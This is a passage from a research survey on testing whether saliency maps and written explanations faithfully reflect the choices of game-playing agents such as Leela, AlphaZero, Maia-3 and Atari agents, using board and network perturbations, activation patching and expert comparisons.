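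Other models explain their own moves. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) introduces QUEEN, which connects a small language model to one of Leela's networks. QUEEN reached an estimated Lichess rating of 2697, close to that of a typical grandmaster. The researchers scored its explanations on the strength of the recommended moves, whether the predicted continuations contained mistakes, and another language model's ratings of the prose. QUEEN did well on the first two. For correct use of chess concepts, it averaged 2.76 out of 5, while GPT-5.6-Sol, the best model in the comparison and also the judge, averaged 3.61.

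To check whether QUEEN copies Leela's preferred move and attaches a reason afterwards, Bhaskar and colleagues tested it on 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value. QUEEN chose a different move from Leela in 53.8% of them. This makes simple copying unlikely, but QUEEN could still choose moves by some process of its own and make up the written reasons.

QUEEN's training method raises some concern that its explanations may not reflect how it chose its move. To produce training examples, an earlier version of the model analysed the positions after three candidate moves, and another language model combined the results into one explanation. QUEEN then learned to write such explanations without running that search. It may therefore write that a move fails to a particular reply because such explanations usually contain a sentence like that, whether or not the reply affected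 its choice. In an example that Bhaskar and colleagues print, the text names the best move before the sentences that explain it, so those sentences cannot have led to the move. A direct test would be to change the position so that the stated reply no longer works and see whether QUEEN changes its move.

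## Tests that change the game position or the network

Researchers can test an explanation by changing the game position or the network, without an expert to supply the right answer. They can therefore also use these tests to check whether the explanations experts would favour are the accurate ones.

### Planted reasons

Researchers can be fairly sure of an agent's reason for choosing an action if they build that reason into its training. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues did this for Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017). They trained a strong agent in each game, then added "hint pixels" to the top of every frame to show which action that agent most favoured. A new agent learned to copy the strong agent's choices from these frames, which it could do most easily by reading the hint pixels. A control agent learned the same task with random hint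 pixels, so it had to use the game itself.

After three million frames of training, all the agents scored at or above human level. The researchers could not tell the two types apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps differed between the types in all three games. The maps came from the same blurring method that Guo and colleagues later compared with human gaze. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Greydanus and colleagues say that checking the maps was a secondary aim of the experiment.

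An experienced Breakout player watches the ball and the paddle. An expert map of a frame would be the same whichever agent was playing, so it could not be right about both agents. Measured against it, the control agent's map would score higher than the map with the hint pixels, although both are accurate. A faulty method that always highlighted the ball would score better on the hint-trained agent than a faithful one.

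Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of the two Breakout agents. Before seeing the maps, 68% of the students wrongly thought that the hint-trained agent relied mainly on the ball, and 48% judged it to have the more robust strategy, against 35% for the control agent. After seeing the maps, 26% judged the hint-trained agent's strategy more robust, and 58% chose the control agent's.

The evidence that the agents relied on the hints comes from their training and from the maps. Scrambling the hints during play and checking the score would have confirmed this independently. In some frames, the maps marked the ball as well as the hints. A cue that reveals the whole answer is also easy to detect, and a method that finds it might still miss an agent's slight dependence on one pawn.

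### Moving the tunnel, the score and the enemies

Most agents have no planted hint, and researchers have to interpret their maps. In one Pong sequence, the map marked the agent's own paddle and little else, even as the ball approached. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of actions that exploited the game's predictability. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 such claims from 11 papers. Forty proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further evidence.

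Atrey and colleagues then tested three such claims with Toybox, a version of the Atari games in which a researcher can set the position of every object. Moving an enemy in Toybox produces an ordinary frame, whereas blurring a patch of the screen produces a picture that the game could never show. They put each claim in the same form: object X is salient, so the agent has learned to represent Y, which leads to behaviour Z. From a claim in this form, a researcher can predict what should happen to the saliency map when the object moves.

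Breakout agents often knock a tunnel through the wall so that the ball can bounce along the top of the bricks. In one frame, the saliency map highlighted the tunnel, which suggests that the agent was aiming at it. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the map should still highlight the tunnel after the wall moves sideways. But the tunnel's saliency fell when the researchers moved the wall to the left and rose when they moved it to the right. The pattern also changed when they reflected the ball, paddle and bricks together.

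The map may have been accurate in all of these frames. Perhaps the agent had learned to respond to a gap in one part of the wall, and "tunnel" was a human concept with no counterpart in the network. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2022) note that when a claim fails, either the map or a person's interpretation of it could be wrong.

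The second claim concerned Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character. Atrey and colleagues overwrote the display in four ways: holding it fixed, counting it down from 3,000, resetting it to zero every few steps, or filling it with random numbers. The agent's rewards changed in every case, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score stayed close to the original. Changes in saliency and reward correlated only weakly, at 0.04 to 0.27.

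Atrey and colleagues count this against the maps, and it does show that a map cannot distinguish a harmless change to the score from a damaging one. By the causal definition, though, the maps were right to mark the score. Changing the display changed how the agent played, so the display was a real reason for its choices. This is surprising because no human player needs to read the score to decide where to go, and the mark would have counted as an error in a comparison with an expert's map.

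The third claim came from an impression that enemies close to the player were more salient, as one would expect of an agent that had learned to avoid them. Over 1,000 frames, the correlations between distance and saliency for the five enemies ranged from −0.30 to 0.12, with no consistent direction. When the researchers moved the enemies nearer or farther away, the correlations were all close to zero. The researchers had seen a plausible pattern that was not in the data, which is a reason to distrust judging any saliency map by eye.

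These experiments covered two games and one training method, so they show how interpretations can fail but not how often. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and experiments to test them.

### Five saliency methods on four games

Huber and colleagues compared methods without relying on people to interpret the maps. They trained agents on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, and tested five perturbation methods: SARFA, the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, Occlusion Sensitivity, LIME and RISE. Occlusion Sensitivity covers a patch of the screen and records how far the value of the chosen action falls, much as Iyer and colleagues' method does for a chess piece. RISE covers the screen with thousands of random patterns and averages the results.

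The parameter check replaces an agent's trained weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting with the output layer. A map that depends on what the agent learned should change. Most methods passed, but Greydanus and colleagues' maps changed little when the output layer was randomized, even though that layer most directly influences the choice of action. Their formula sums the changes in every action's value. When Huber and colleagues counted only the chosen action, the maps became far more sensitive to the output layer. The check can rule a method out, but passing it does not show that the maps are accurate.

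For accuracy, the researchers used input degradation, in a version that starts with the whole frame covered. They uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame, beginning with those the map scored highest, and recorded the agent's output after each step. If the map is faithful, the output should recover quickly, giving a large area under the curve. They measured the value *q* of the chosen action *a* in frame *I*, and also its advantage:

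*A*(*I*, *a*) = *q*(*I*, *a*) − the average of *q*(*I*, *k*) over all actions *k*.

If uncovering an object raises the value of every action equally, the advantage stays the same. It is therefore the better measure of the reasons for a choice. These are the average areas for the advantage over 1,000 frames per game, including a version of SARFA that blurs circles of the screen instead of blacking them out:

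| Game | Frame covered with | SARFA, black | SARFA, blur | Greydanus | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | Black | 1.70 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Breakout | Black | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Frostbite | Black | 1.22 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders | Black | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Random noise | −0.74 | 1.12 | −0.03 | −0.22 |
| Breakout | Random noise | −0.92 | −0.40 | −1.52 | −0.76 |
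| Frostbite | Random noise | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Space Invaders | Random noise | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

When the test used a black cover, the black version of SARFA beat every other method in three games and lost only to a form of LIME in Breakout. When the test used random noise instead, this version's maps did worse than random maps in all four games. The blur version beat random maps in all eight comparisons, though some of the gaps are small compared with the variation between frames. A method's rank therefore depends heavily on whether its perturbation resembles the one used in the test.

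In the chess study, SARFA matched experts' marks better than the Greydanus and Iyer methods did. Only SARFA and the Greydanus method appear in both studies. When both use blurring, SARFA also ranks higher on faithfulness in every row of the table, which agrees with the ranking based on experts' marks. However, the black version of SARFA ranks below the Greydanus method in three of the four games when the cover is random noise.

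This agreement is weak support for the expert standard. Two rankings of two methods would agree half the time by chance, and the studies used different games and different agents. The agreement also depends on what the test measures. When Huber and colleagues measured the plain value of the action in Ms. Pac-Man, using a black cover, Occlusion Sensitivity scored 3.08 and SARFA 0.83. Experts had marked the pieces needed for a particular move, which is closer to what the advantage measures.

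Huber and colleagues looked at SARFA maps for Ms. Pac-Man and found that none marked the score display, while maps from the other methods often did. They point out that a player doesn't need the score to choose the right action. An agent can still depend on it, though, as the Amidar agent did. To find out whether SARFA was right to leave the display out, a researcher would have to overwrite the score and see whether the Ms. Pac-Man agent's actions changed.

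Input degradation has its own weakness because it shows agents mostly covered frames, which they never see in a real game. Some agents even gave a completely covered frame a higher value than the original.

### Hiding pieces from a chess network

An agent can cope better with hidden information if it learns to play that way. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, apply this idea to chess with two networks that train together. The first, a masker, looks at the whole board and gives each piece a probability of staying visible. A random draw then decides which pieces to hide. The second network receives only the visible pieces and tries to reproduce the move probabilities of an existing chess network. Training minimises

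mismatch with the existing network + λ Σ *P*(*i*),

where *P*(*i*) is the probability that input *i* stays visible and λ sets the price of showing it. The masker therefore learns to hide whatever the second network can do without, and the probabilities serve as the map.

The second network cannot use a piece it never receives, which is a stronger guarantee than any of the five methods in the Atari benchmark can give. But the guarantee doesn't cover the existing network, which still receives the whole board and may depend on pieces that the second network learned to ignore.

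Some of the maps also look odd to a chess player. In one mate-in-one position, the black king had a low score, even though the point of the move was to attack it. Hammersborg and Strümke suggest that the network could infer where the king was, because a king and rook often stand together in that corner. When they moved the king to a less usual square, its score rose considerably.

The choice of move probably still depended on the king's position. The masker sees the king, so hiding it only when it stands on its usual square would reveal its position to the second network. Hammersborg and Strümke acknowledge that the training may lead the networks to disguise information instead of removing it. The same problem occurs with the text classifier that decides from "Iran" and passes on "disappointed". An expert would therefore have good reason to object to the king's low score, even though the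 map comes with a guarantee.

Empty squares also remain a problem. The mask hides a piece by setting its entry in the input to zero, which is also how the input represents an empty square. The second network therefore receives the same input whether or not the mask covers an empty square, and the map's score for h6 in the queen sacrifice would not show why it matters that h6 is empty.

*Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a related test in a simpler game, Connect Four. Two pairs compete, each made up of a masker and a player, and the masker decides which pieces' colours to show its player. A masker that picks out the useful information should help its partner win, but this rewards information that is useful for playing well, whether or not another agent used it.

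*Evaluating Interpretability Methods for DNNs in Game-Playing Agents* (2022) applies several saliency methods to a network that evaluates positions in Breakthrough, a game in which two sides race identical pieces across a board. It reports that the more applicable methods gave insight into the importance of different pieces and other game knowledge the network had learned. Such insight is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. Breakthrough would suit a stricter removal test than chess would, because it has no kings, so removing a piece can't create an illegal check.

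### Future moves inside Leela

A test that changes the board shows which features an agent's choice depends on, but not how the agent uses them. Activation patching, which copies a network's internal activity on an altered position into its processing of the original, can show more of the computation between the board and the choice. Jenner and colleagues used it on thousands of chess puzzles like the one in which White plays a knight to g6 and then mates with a rook on h4.

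They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela's policy network solved and a weaker version of it did not. For each puzzle, a program tried many small changes to a single piece or square and selected those that had a large effect on Leela's preferred move but little effect on the weaker network. The altered board therefore differed from the original in a detail that affected Leela's move but that simple rules of thumb would mostly miss.

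The researchers then copied activity from the altered board, one square and one layer at a time, and measured how far the log odds of the correct move, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), fell. In layer 10, copying the activity for the square where White's second move would land reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the altered square and the square where the first move landed, the most influential square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

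One attention head, a component that passes information between squares, often carried information from the landing square of White's second move to the landing square of White's first. A single number controls how strongly it does so in a given position. Setting that number to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 numbers together. A probe also identified the future landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

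These results give some support to experts' accounts. A master would explain the knight move by saying that the rook arrives on h4, and Leela's choice depends on activity at h4. However, the evidence comes from an unusual sample. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original puzzles.

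*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to later moves and found effects up to the seventh, counting each side's moves separately, though the evidence for the seventh was weak. The head that carries information back mattered most in puzzles where the opponent captured the first piece to move and the line ended in mate, and less in other types. A master might explain all of these lines in the same way, but Leela appears to process them differently from one another.

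Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which Leela assigned two lines about equal probability. Disrupting the landing square of a later move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other line. A complete explanation of the choice would therefore have to include the rejected line, which a short expert comment might leave out. Cruz cannot rule out that these results reflect sophisticated pattern matching rather than planning.

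### Solutions lost in the last layers

Leela's policy network can also rank the correct move first in an intermediate layer but choose a different move in its final output. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) showed this by reading off the move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 puzzles where this happened, which they call forgotten puzzles, and 23,601 that the network solved.

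The network still used look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles, but something else outweighed it. Patching the landing square of the player's second move again had an unusually large effect, and a probe could predict that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In one forgotten mate in two, cutting the single link in the attention head reduced the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%.

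Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network preferred safe play. In 87% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involved a sacrifice, and in 68%, the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. Its late layers also increasingly favoured moves that protected its own king and reduced the opponent's threats. To test the idea, they altered the activity at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

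This is good evidence that safety affects the choice, but the change did more than let through solutions the network had already found. On a general set of puzzles, the changed network also solved 34% of those that no layer had solved before, and failed 129 that the original had solved. Weakening the preference for safe moves will tend to help in puzzles, where the winning move is often a sacrifice. Random changes of the same size helped less, so safety is a plausible main cause. Sandmann and colleagues have not worked out how the late layers implement the preference.

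An explanation tool applied to a forgotten puzzle might correctly report that Leela represents the mating line, and a master would recognise the solution and approve. But Leela played a different move, partly because of a preference in its last layers that the explanation omits. A researcher using activation patching can make the same error by measuring effects only on the correct move. To explain the choice, the researcher also has to measure effects on the move Leela played.

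### A proposed test with paired positions

The bishop-knight problems could test an agent and its saliency map together. In these problems, swapping one piece moved the relevant region, and experts' gaze followed it. This proposed experiment has not been completed.

The researcher runs the agent on both versions of each of the eight problems and makes a saliency map for each version. The move flips if the agent finds the best move in both versions. The map flips if, in both versions, it puts more weight on the relevant region than on the irrelevant one. For example, the map would flip if it put 50% of its weight on the left and 20% on the right in the bishop version, but 15% on the left and 45% on the right in the knight version.

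| Agent's move | Saliency map | Score against experts | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips | Flips | High | The map follows the agent's choice and may be faithful |
| Flips | Stays | Low | The map probably misses something that changed the choice |
| Stays | Flips | High | The map may describe the position instead of the agent |
| Stays | Stays | Low | The map may be faithful to an agent that ignored the change |

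When the agent's move flips with the swap, a faithful map should usually agree with the experts. When the move stays the same, scoring maps by their agreement with experts can favor the wrong map. For example, an agent that plays rook to a8 in both versions has failed to respond to the swap. A map that shifts to the other side of the board would match the experts but might have little to do with the agent. A map that stays on the left would score lower, even though it may accurately explain the mistake.

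These interpretations are only likely, so the researcher should also record the probability of each move. If the swap raises the probability of the new best move from 5% to 40% without making it the agent's first choice, the swap did influence the agent, and some shift in the map is justified. An agent might also make the same move in both versions for different reasons. Removing the pieces that the map marks, one at a time, would help settle such cases. If the agent changes to a second wrong move, the pair does not fit the table and needs separate study.

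A map that marks only the moving piece and its destination could flip whenever the move does, without explaining anything, so the researcher should leave those squares out before adding up the weights. The researcher should also check the swapped piece separately, because it may be a real reason for the chosen move in both versions. A map that gives it most of the weight could then be faithful without flipping.

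A strong engine would probably solve every problem, leaving the bottom half of the table empty. The policies that Sandmann and colleagues read from Leela's layers would provide weaker agents. In their tournament, the policies' ratings ranged from 609 after the first layer to 1670 after the second-last, compared with 2268 for the full network. Perturbation maps need only an agent's output, so they would work on all of these policies.

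Eight pairs are enough for a rough test. A map that favoured one region at random would flip in a quarter of the pairs on average, and in five or more of the eight only about 3% of the time. But eight are too few to reliably distinguish a method whose map flips in seven pairs from one whose map flips in six.

The altered puzzles that Jenner and colleagues generated could supply thousands more pairs. The weaker network serves as a control, because each alteration changes its preference very little but changes Leela's a great deal. A faithful method should therefore show a large change in the reasons for Leela's choice and a smaller one for the weaker network. If the two networks' maps changed in the same way, the method would probably be describing the board rather than each network's reasons.

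## When experts and machines should attend to different things

An agent can play well for reasons that no expert shares. A faithful map of those reasons will disagree with an expert map, and the disagreement is then no fault in the explanation. People and programs differ in several known ways, and each leads to its own kind of mismatch:

| Source of the difference | Typical mismatch | Prediction to check |
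|---|---|---|
| Eyesight and memory | The agent's map marks something that players remember and seldom look at | A sudden change to it affects the agent at once, but players only after their next glance |
| Storage inside the network | A map of internal activity marks a square that seems irrelevant | Copying in different activity for that square changes the move, even if changing what stands there does not |
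| Search depth | Experts and the agent mark pieces from different continuations | Limiting the agent's search brings the two maps closer together |
| Time horizon and training goal | The agent's map marks things that affect its reward but matter little to players | Retraining with another horizon or reward shifts the map |
| Experts' habits | Experts dwell on a familiar pattern that the agent's map leaves out | Removing the pattern changes the experts' move but not the agent's |
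| Knowledge that experts lack | The agent's map marks a feature that experts dismiss | Changing the feature changes the agent's move, and moves that ignore it do worse |

The predictions are essential, because an analyst who has already seen a mismatch could think of an innocent reason for almost any of them.

### Eyesight, memory and storage

People rely partly on memory and peripheral vision, which gaze maps don't record, whereas Leela's network receives all 64 squares at once. Guo and colleagues found that people typically attend to fewer regions than Atari agents do. They suggest that designers who train an agent with human gaze data should encourage it to attend to the places people look, without penalizing it for attending to others.

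Players rarely looked at the oxygen bar in Seaquest, and one proposed explanation is that they remembered its level. If so, a sudden change to the bar should alter the agent's next action, while players should carry on as before until they next check it. If players don't react after checking it, memory cannot explain the mismatch between their attention and the agent's.

Inside the network, information about one square can be stored at another. In the puzzle where White plays a knight to g6 and then mates with a rook on h4, Jenner and colleagues compared the original board with a copy altered only at h6. Copying activity from the altered board had its largest effect at h6 in an early layer, at h4 in the middle layers and at g6 in the late ones. So by the middle of the network, activity at h4 carried much of the effect of the change at h6. A saliency map made by altering the board would mark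 h6, while a map of activity in layer 10 would mark h4, and both could be accurate.

Conversely, an expert calculating this line would look at the squares involved in Black's replies, but Jenner and colleagues found no unusual effect from copying activity for those squares. One explanation they consider is that disrupting the network's information about the best defence does not make the attack look worse, so the winning move keeps its probability. Cruz used probes and found information about the squares of the opponent's moves, possibly in an indirect form that activation patching misses. An expert who objected that a patching map left out the defence might therefore be right.

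### How far ahead people look

Planning complicates the comparison because players also look at squares that matter only later in a line, or sequence of moves. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied planning in a simpler game than chess, in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4×9 board. They fitted a computer model to each person's moves. The model scores positions by counting simple patterns, explores the most promising lines first, abandons lines that look poor and sometimes overlooks a pattern. They defined planning depth as the length of the best line in the model's search.

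Thirty people played over five sessions. They planned about a quarter of a move deeper with each session, and they overlooked fewer patterns. Their ratings rose by about 90 points, and van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. Planning depth and attention also improved with practice among 1,000 users of a mobile version.

These players were learners rather than masters. Their estimated search depths also depend on the model, and are lower if the model stops searching once its choice is unlikely to change. The increase in depth with practice remains after such changes to the model, so it is more trustworthy than the exact number of moves. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* uses the same data to build its model of an expert player, which searches about five moves deep.

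An eye tracker recorded where ten other players looked. The time they spent looking at each empty square correlated at 0.535 with how often the model visited that square in its search. This supports the idea that players are sometimes planning when they look at empty squares. It also means that gaze maps of the same position can differ because one player planned further ahead than another.

A chess engine can examine far more lines than a person, so its choice may depend on pieces that no player considered. If search depth explains a mismatch, limiting the engine's search to a few moves ahead should make its causal map more like the expert map. If the maps still differ as much, something other than search depth must explain the mismatch.

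### Rewards that differ from the player's goal

Training goals can create an equally large difference in what experts and machines should attend to. In the Atari game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to reach her joey, but she also earns points by punching monkeys. Blüml and colleagues report that agents prioritize fighting over the rescue. A saliency map that marked the monkeys but not the joey could be faithful to such an agent, even if it looked odd to someone attempting the rescue.

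Delfosse and colleagues built agents that let a user remove inputs or add rewards. With this guidance, their Kangaroo agents reached a completion score of 100% on the intended goal. A faithful map should give the joey more weight for a guided agent than for an unguided one. This is easy to check because both agents play the same game.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A strong agent may also have learned something experts have not. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for such ideas in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. In one of their positions, most players would continue the attack on Black's exposed king by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board, the only plan that keeps White's advantage. An expert map centred on the black king would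 be a poor standard for explaining that move.

Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a list of weights, *v*, on the network's internal activity. AlphaZero's search supplies the examples, because it contains both the line AlphaZero prefers and lines it considered worse. If *z*⁺(*t*) and *z*⁻(*t*) are the activity after *t* moves of the preferred line and of a worse one, the method

minimises Σ|*v*(*i*)|, subject to *v* · *z*⁺(*t*) ≥ *v* · *z*⁻(*t*) at every step *t*.

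Minimising the sum keeps most of the weights at zero, so each concept uses little of the network. The method has to exclude the all-zero list, which would satisfy the condition trivially. For plans that prevent something, the inequality is reversed. The positions were taken from AlphaZero's own games, and in each one, two versions of its network, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. This choice favours concepts that AlphaZero learned late in training.

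The first filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts by testing whether each could be taught to another program. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. It trained on some of those positions and was tested on the rest. Students improved much more this way than by training on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

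The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild *v* from the main patterns of activity in human games, then from the same number of patterns in AlphaZero's games. The novelty score is

error with human patterns − error with AlphaZero's patterns,

and a concept passed only if the score was positive for every number of patterns they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remainder, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates. The filter detects what is missing from people's games, which is not quite the same as what people don't know. A grandmaster might understand an idea that seldom arises in play.

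Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts. They studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
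| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 25% to 47%. Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But if each concept counts as one observation, these results imply a standard error of at least about 0.3, so the gain is less certain than the published figure suggests.

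The grandmasters may also have just learned to look for stranger moves, a possibility that Schut and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment with student programs included a control in which the programs trained on random positions. A similar control for the grandmasters, using AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions, would have helped to separate the effect of learning the particular concepts from the effect of learning how AlphaZero plays in general.

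Even a perfect result would be stronger evidence that a concept is useful than that it played a role in a given move. The method chose *v* because activity along it distinguishes preferred lines from worse ones, but that activity may not contribute to the preference, just as a probe can detect a concept that the network never uses. The grandmasters saw only positions and moves, not *v*, so they could have learned any regularity that the examples shared. Teaching them also left AlphaZero unchanged. A causal test would weaken the activity along *v* during AlphaZero's search and check whether AlphaZero still chooses the same plan.

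Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero differs from people partly in its habits, such as putting less emphasis on material and switching more readily between the two sides of the board. Experts can hold on to a familiar idea for too long, as in the Einstellung effect, or dismiss a good idea, as the StarCraft experts first did with AlphaStar's extra workers. Schut and colleagues also point to a difference in goals. AlphaZero learned to play the best move, while a person may prefer one that exploits an opponent's weaknesses or lack of time.

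### Agents that learn from human games

Expert maps might better suit an agent that learned from people. Maia-3 was trained on blitz games from the website Lichess, in which each player has only a few minutes. Monroe and colleagues tested it on 884,049 positions from other games, and its largest version predicted the player's move 57.1% of the time. They also trained Leela-CF, a network of the same basic design, on games that Leela had played against itself. Comparing the two networks would largely isolate the effect of the training data, although Leela-CF is more than twice as large.

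Maia-3 may be closer to people because, to predict a blunder, it has to respond to something that accompanies the player's error, perhaps the tempting pattern that misled the player. But it can predict the move without relying on what misled the player. Maia-3 also receives the players' ratings and the seven previous positions, and the earlier positions make its predictions considerably more accurate. Someone solving an unfamiliar puzzle in a laboratory has no earlier positions to use, and usually has more time than a blitz player.

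Self-taught networks still resemble people in some ways. Probes detected human concepts in AlphaZero, and *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that an analysis without concept labels also found several factors that people could interpret.

Maia-3's use of ratings makes another comparison possible, because one network can imitate players of different strengths. For a rating *k*, it blends a learned list of numbers for weak play with another for strong play:

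*e*(*k*) = γ*e*(weak) + (1 − γ)*e*(strong), where γ = (5000 − *k*) / 5000.

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, raised this setting from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100 and left the rest of the network unchanged. The network was the medium-sized Maia-3, which has eight layers of 16 attention heads. At each setting, Litman switched off one head at a time and measured how far the raw score of a move changed. If *m*(*l*) is the total change from the heads in layer *l*, the average depth is

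*D* = Σ *l* · *m*(*l*) / Σ *m*(*l*).

*D* rose at every step for forks, in which one piece attacks the king and queen at once. It rose by 0.88 layers in total for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. One early head contributed about the same amount to forks at every setting, while two later heads became far more important for knight forks. The best alternative moves also shifted deeper while becoming less probable, so the fork's rising probability does not explain the shift.

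Nearly two-thirds of the shift for knight forks came between settings of 700 and 1200, and only 0.14 layers came above 1800. The result therefore mostly reflects the difference between beginners and stronger amateurs. Most players counted as experts in the eye-movement experiments were well above that range.

Litman notes that the direction of the shift between layers matches van Opheusden and colleagues' finding that practised players plan further ahead. The resemblance is loose, because layers are stages of computation, not future moves. Compared with other moves in the same positions, the first move of a mate in three shifted no further than a mate in one. Litman's experiment identifies which heads mattered at each rating setting but does not establish whether different squares mattered too. Because they may have, a fair comparison would set Maia-3's rating close to that of the players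 who supplied the expert map.

A researcher could use the bishop-knight problems from the eye-movement experiments to test directly whether expert maps suit Maia-3 better than Leela-CF. Move prediction and the depth of the heads don't measure this. The researcher would remove pieces one at a time to build causal maps for both networks, keep only the positions where both choose the experts' move, and correlate each map with the players' gaze. If Maia-3's correlation were clearly higher, experts would be a better standard for it than for Leela-CF. Repeating the test at several of Maia-3's rating settings would show whether beginners' gaze fits a low setting best.

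### A procedure for judging a mismatch

A mismatch can also come from a fault. The agent may depend on a spurious cue, as the agents with planted hints did, or the explanation may mark something that the agent ignores. A researcher can distinguish these cases from an innocent difference in four steps:

1. Name the source of difference that would explain the mismatch.
2. Predict how changing the disputed feature would affect the agent's choice if that explanation is right, and how it would affect the choice if the agent relies on a spurious cue.
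3. Make the change, and record the probabilities of all the leading moves.
4. Compare the result with both predictions.

If the probabilities barely change, the map probably marked the feature incorrectly, unless another feature has the same effect on the agent's choice. If the choice changes, the map marked the feature correctly, and the quality of the new move helps to show whether the agent has a fault. The agent has adapted if it finds another good move, but if it starts to blunder, it may have been relying on a cue that only happened to accompany good moves.

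The altered task should be no harder than the original. Blüml and colleagues argue that a worse result on a harder version might only reflect trouble adapting, so they prefer changes that leave people playing as well as before or better. One of their changes shifts the shields in Space Invaders by one to three pixels, which players often don't notice.

### A bishop move that provokes a pawn

One of the puzzles from the grandmaster study suits this procedure. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moves the bishop to g5, and if Black attacks it by moving a pawn from h7 to h6, the bishop retreats to e3. Both lines then reach the same position with Black to move, except that Black's pawn is on h6 in AlphaZero's line. According to Schut and colleagues, the pawn on h6 makes Black's king vulnerable, so White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop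 and have the better position. The same sacrifice loses if the pawn is still on h7.

Suppose an explanation of AlphaZero's move emphasizes h6 and an expert map does not. Either search depth or superior knowledge could explain the mismatch. If search supplies the idea, the network alone should choose e3 and the full engine should switch to g5. If the network has learned the idea, it should choose g5 without any search. White's recapture after the queen sacrifice is the eleventh single move in the line, counting the bishop move as the first. Cruz found that seven single moves is near the limit for Leela's network, so a choice of g5 without search would suggest that the network recognises the pattern instead of calculating the whole line.

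A researcher could next give the engine the two nearly identical positions and check whether it rates White's position higher with the pawn on h6. A higher rating would confirm that the pawn affects the evaluation, but the engine might still choose g5 because of other lines. To check this, the researcher could return to the original position and exclude from the search the pawn capture on g4 that lets Black take the queen. If the bishop move to g5 then falls behind e3, the sacrifice was a real reason for choosing it. If g5 stays clearly ahead, the explanation overstates the sacrifice's importance.

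AlphaZero's code is not public, so outsiders would have to use Leela, and would first need to check that it also chooses g5.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The procedure also suits the Pong agents whose saliency maps highlighted the opponent's paddle. An innocent explanation would be that the agents used the paddle to choose where to aim their returns, not to locate the ball.

Freezing the opponent's paddle distinguishes an agent that uses it for aiming from one that uses it as a substitute for the ball. The first should still reach the ball, though it may hit it in a different direction, while the second should move to the wrong place. Blüml and colleagues built this test by altering the game's memory. Whenever the ball travels towards the agent, their program overwrites the opponent's vertical position with its previous value, so the opponent stays still, which would not make the game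 harder for a person.

The agents' scores fell, and when the opponent was hidden they failed to catch the ball at all. Bad aim could explain the lower scores but not the failure to catch the ball, so the fault was in the agents, not in the map. Delfosse and colleagues then corrected this fault in agents that choose from a list of named measurements by removing the distance between the two paddles from the list.

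A similar test can resolve a mismatch in which something is missing from the map. For example, Greydanus and colleagues inferred from a map that their Pong agent was following a routine and not the ball. A researcher could check this by shifting the ball slightly in mid-flight. If the paddle still goes to the old meeting point, the agent is following a routine and the map correctly omitted the ball. If the paddle adjusts, the agent was tracking the ball and the map should have included it.
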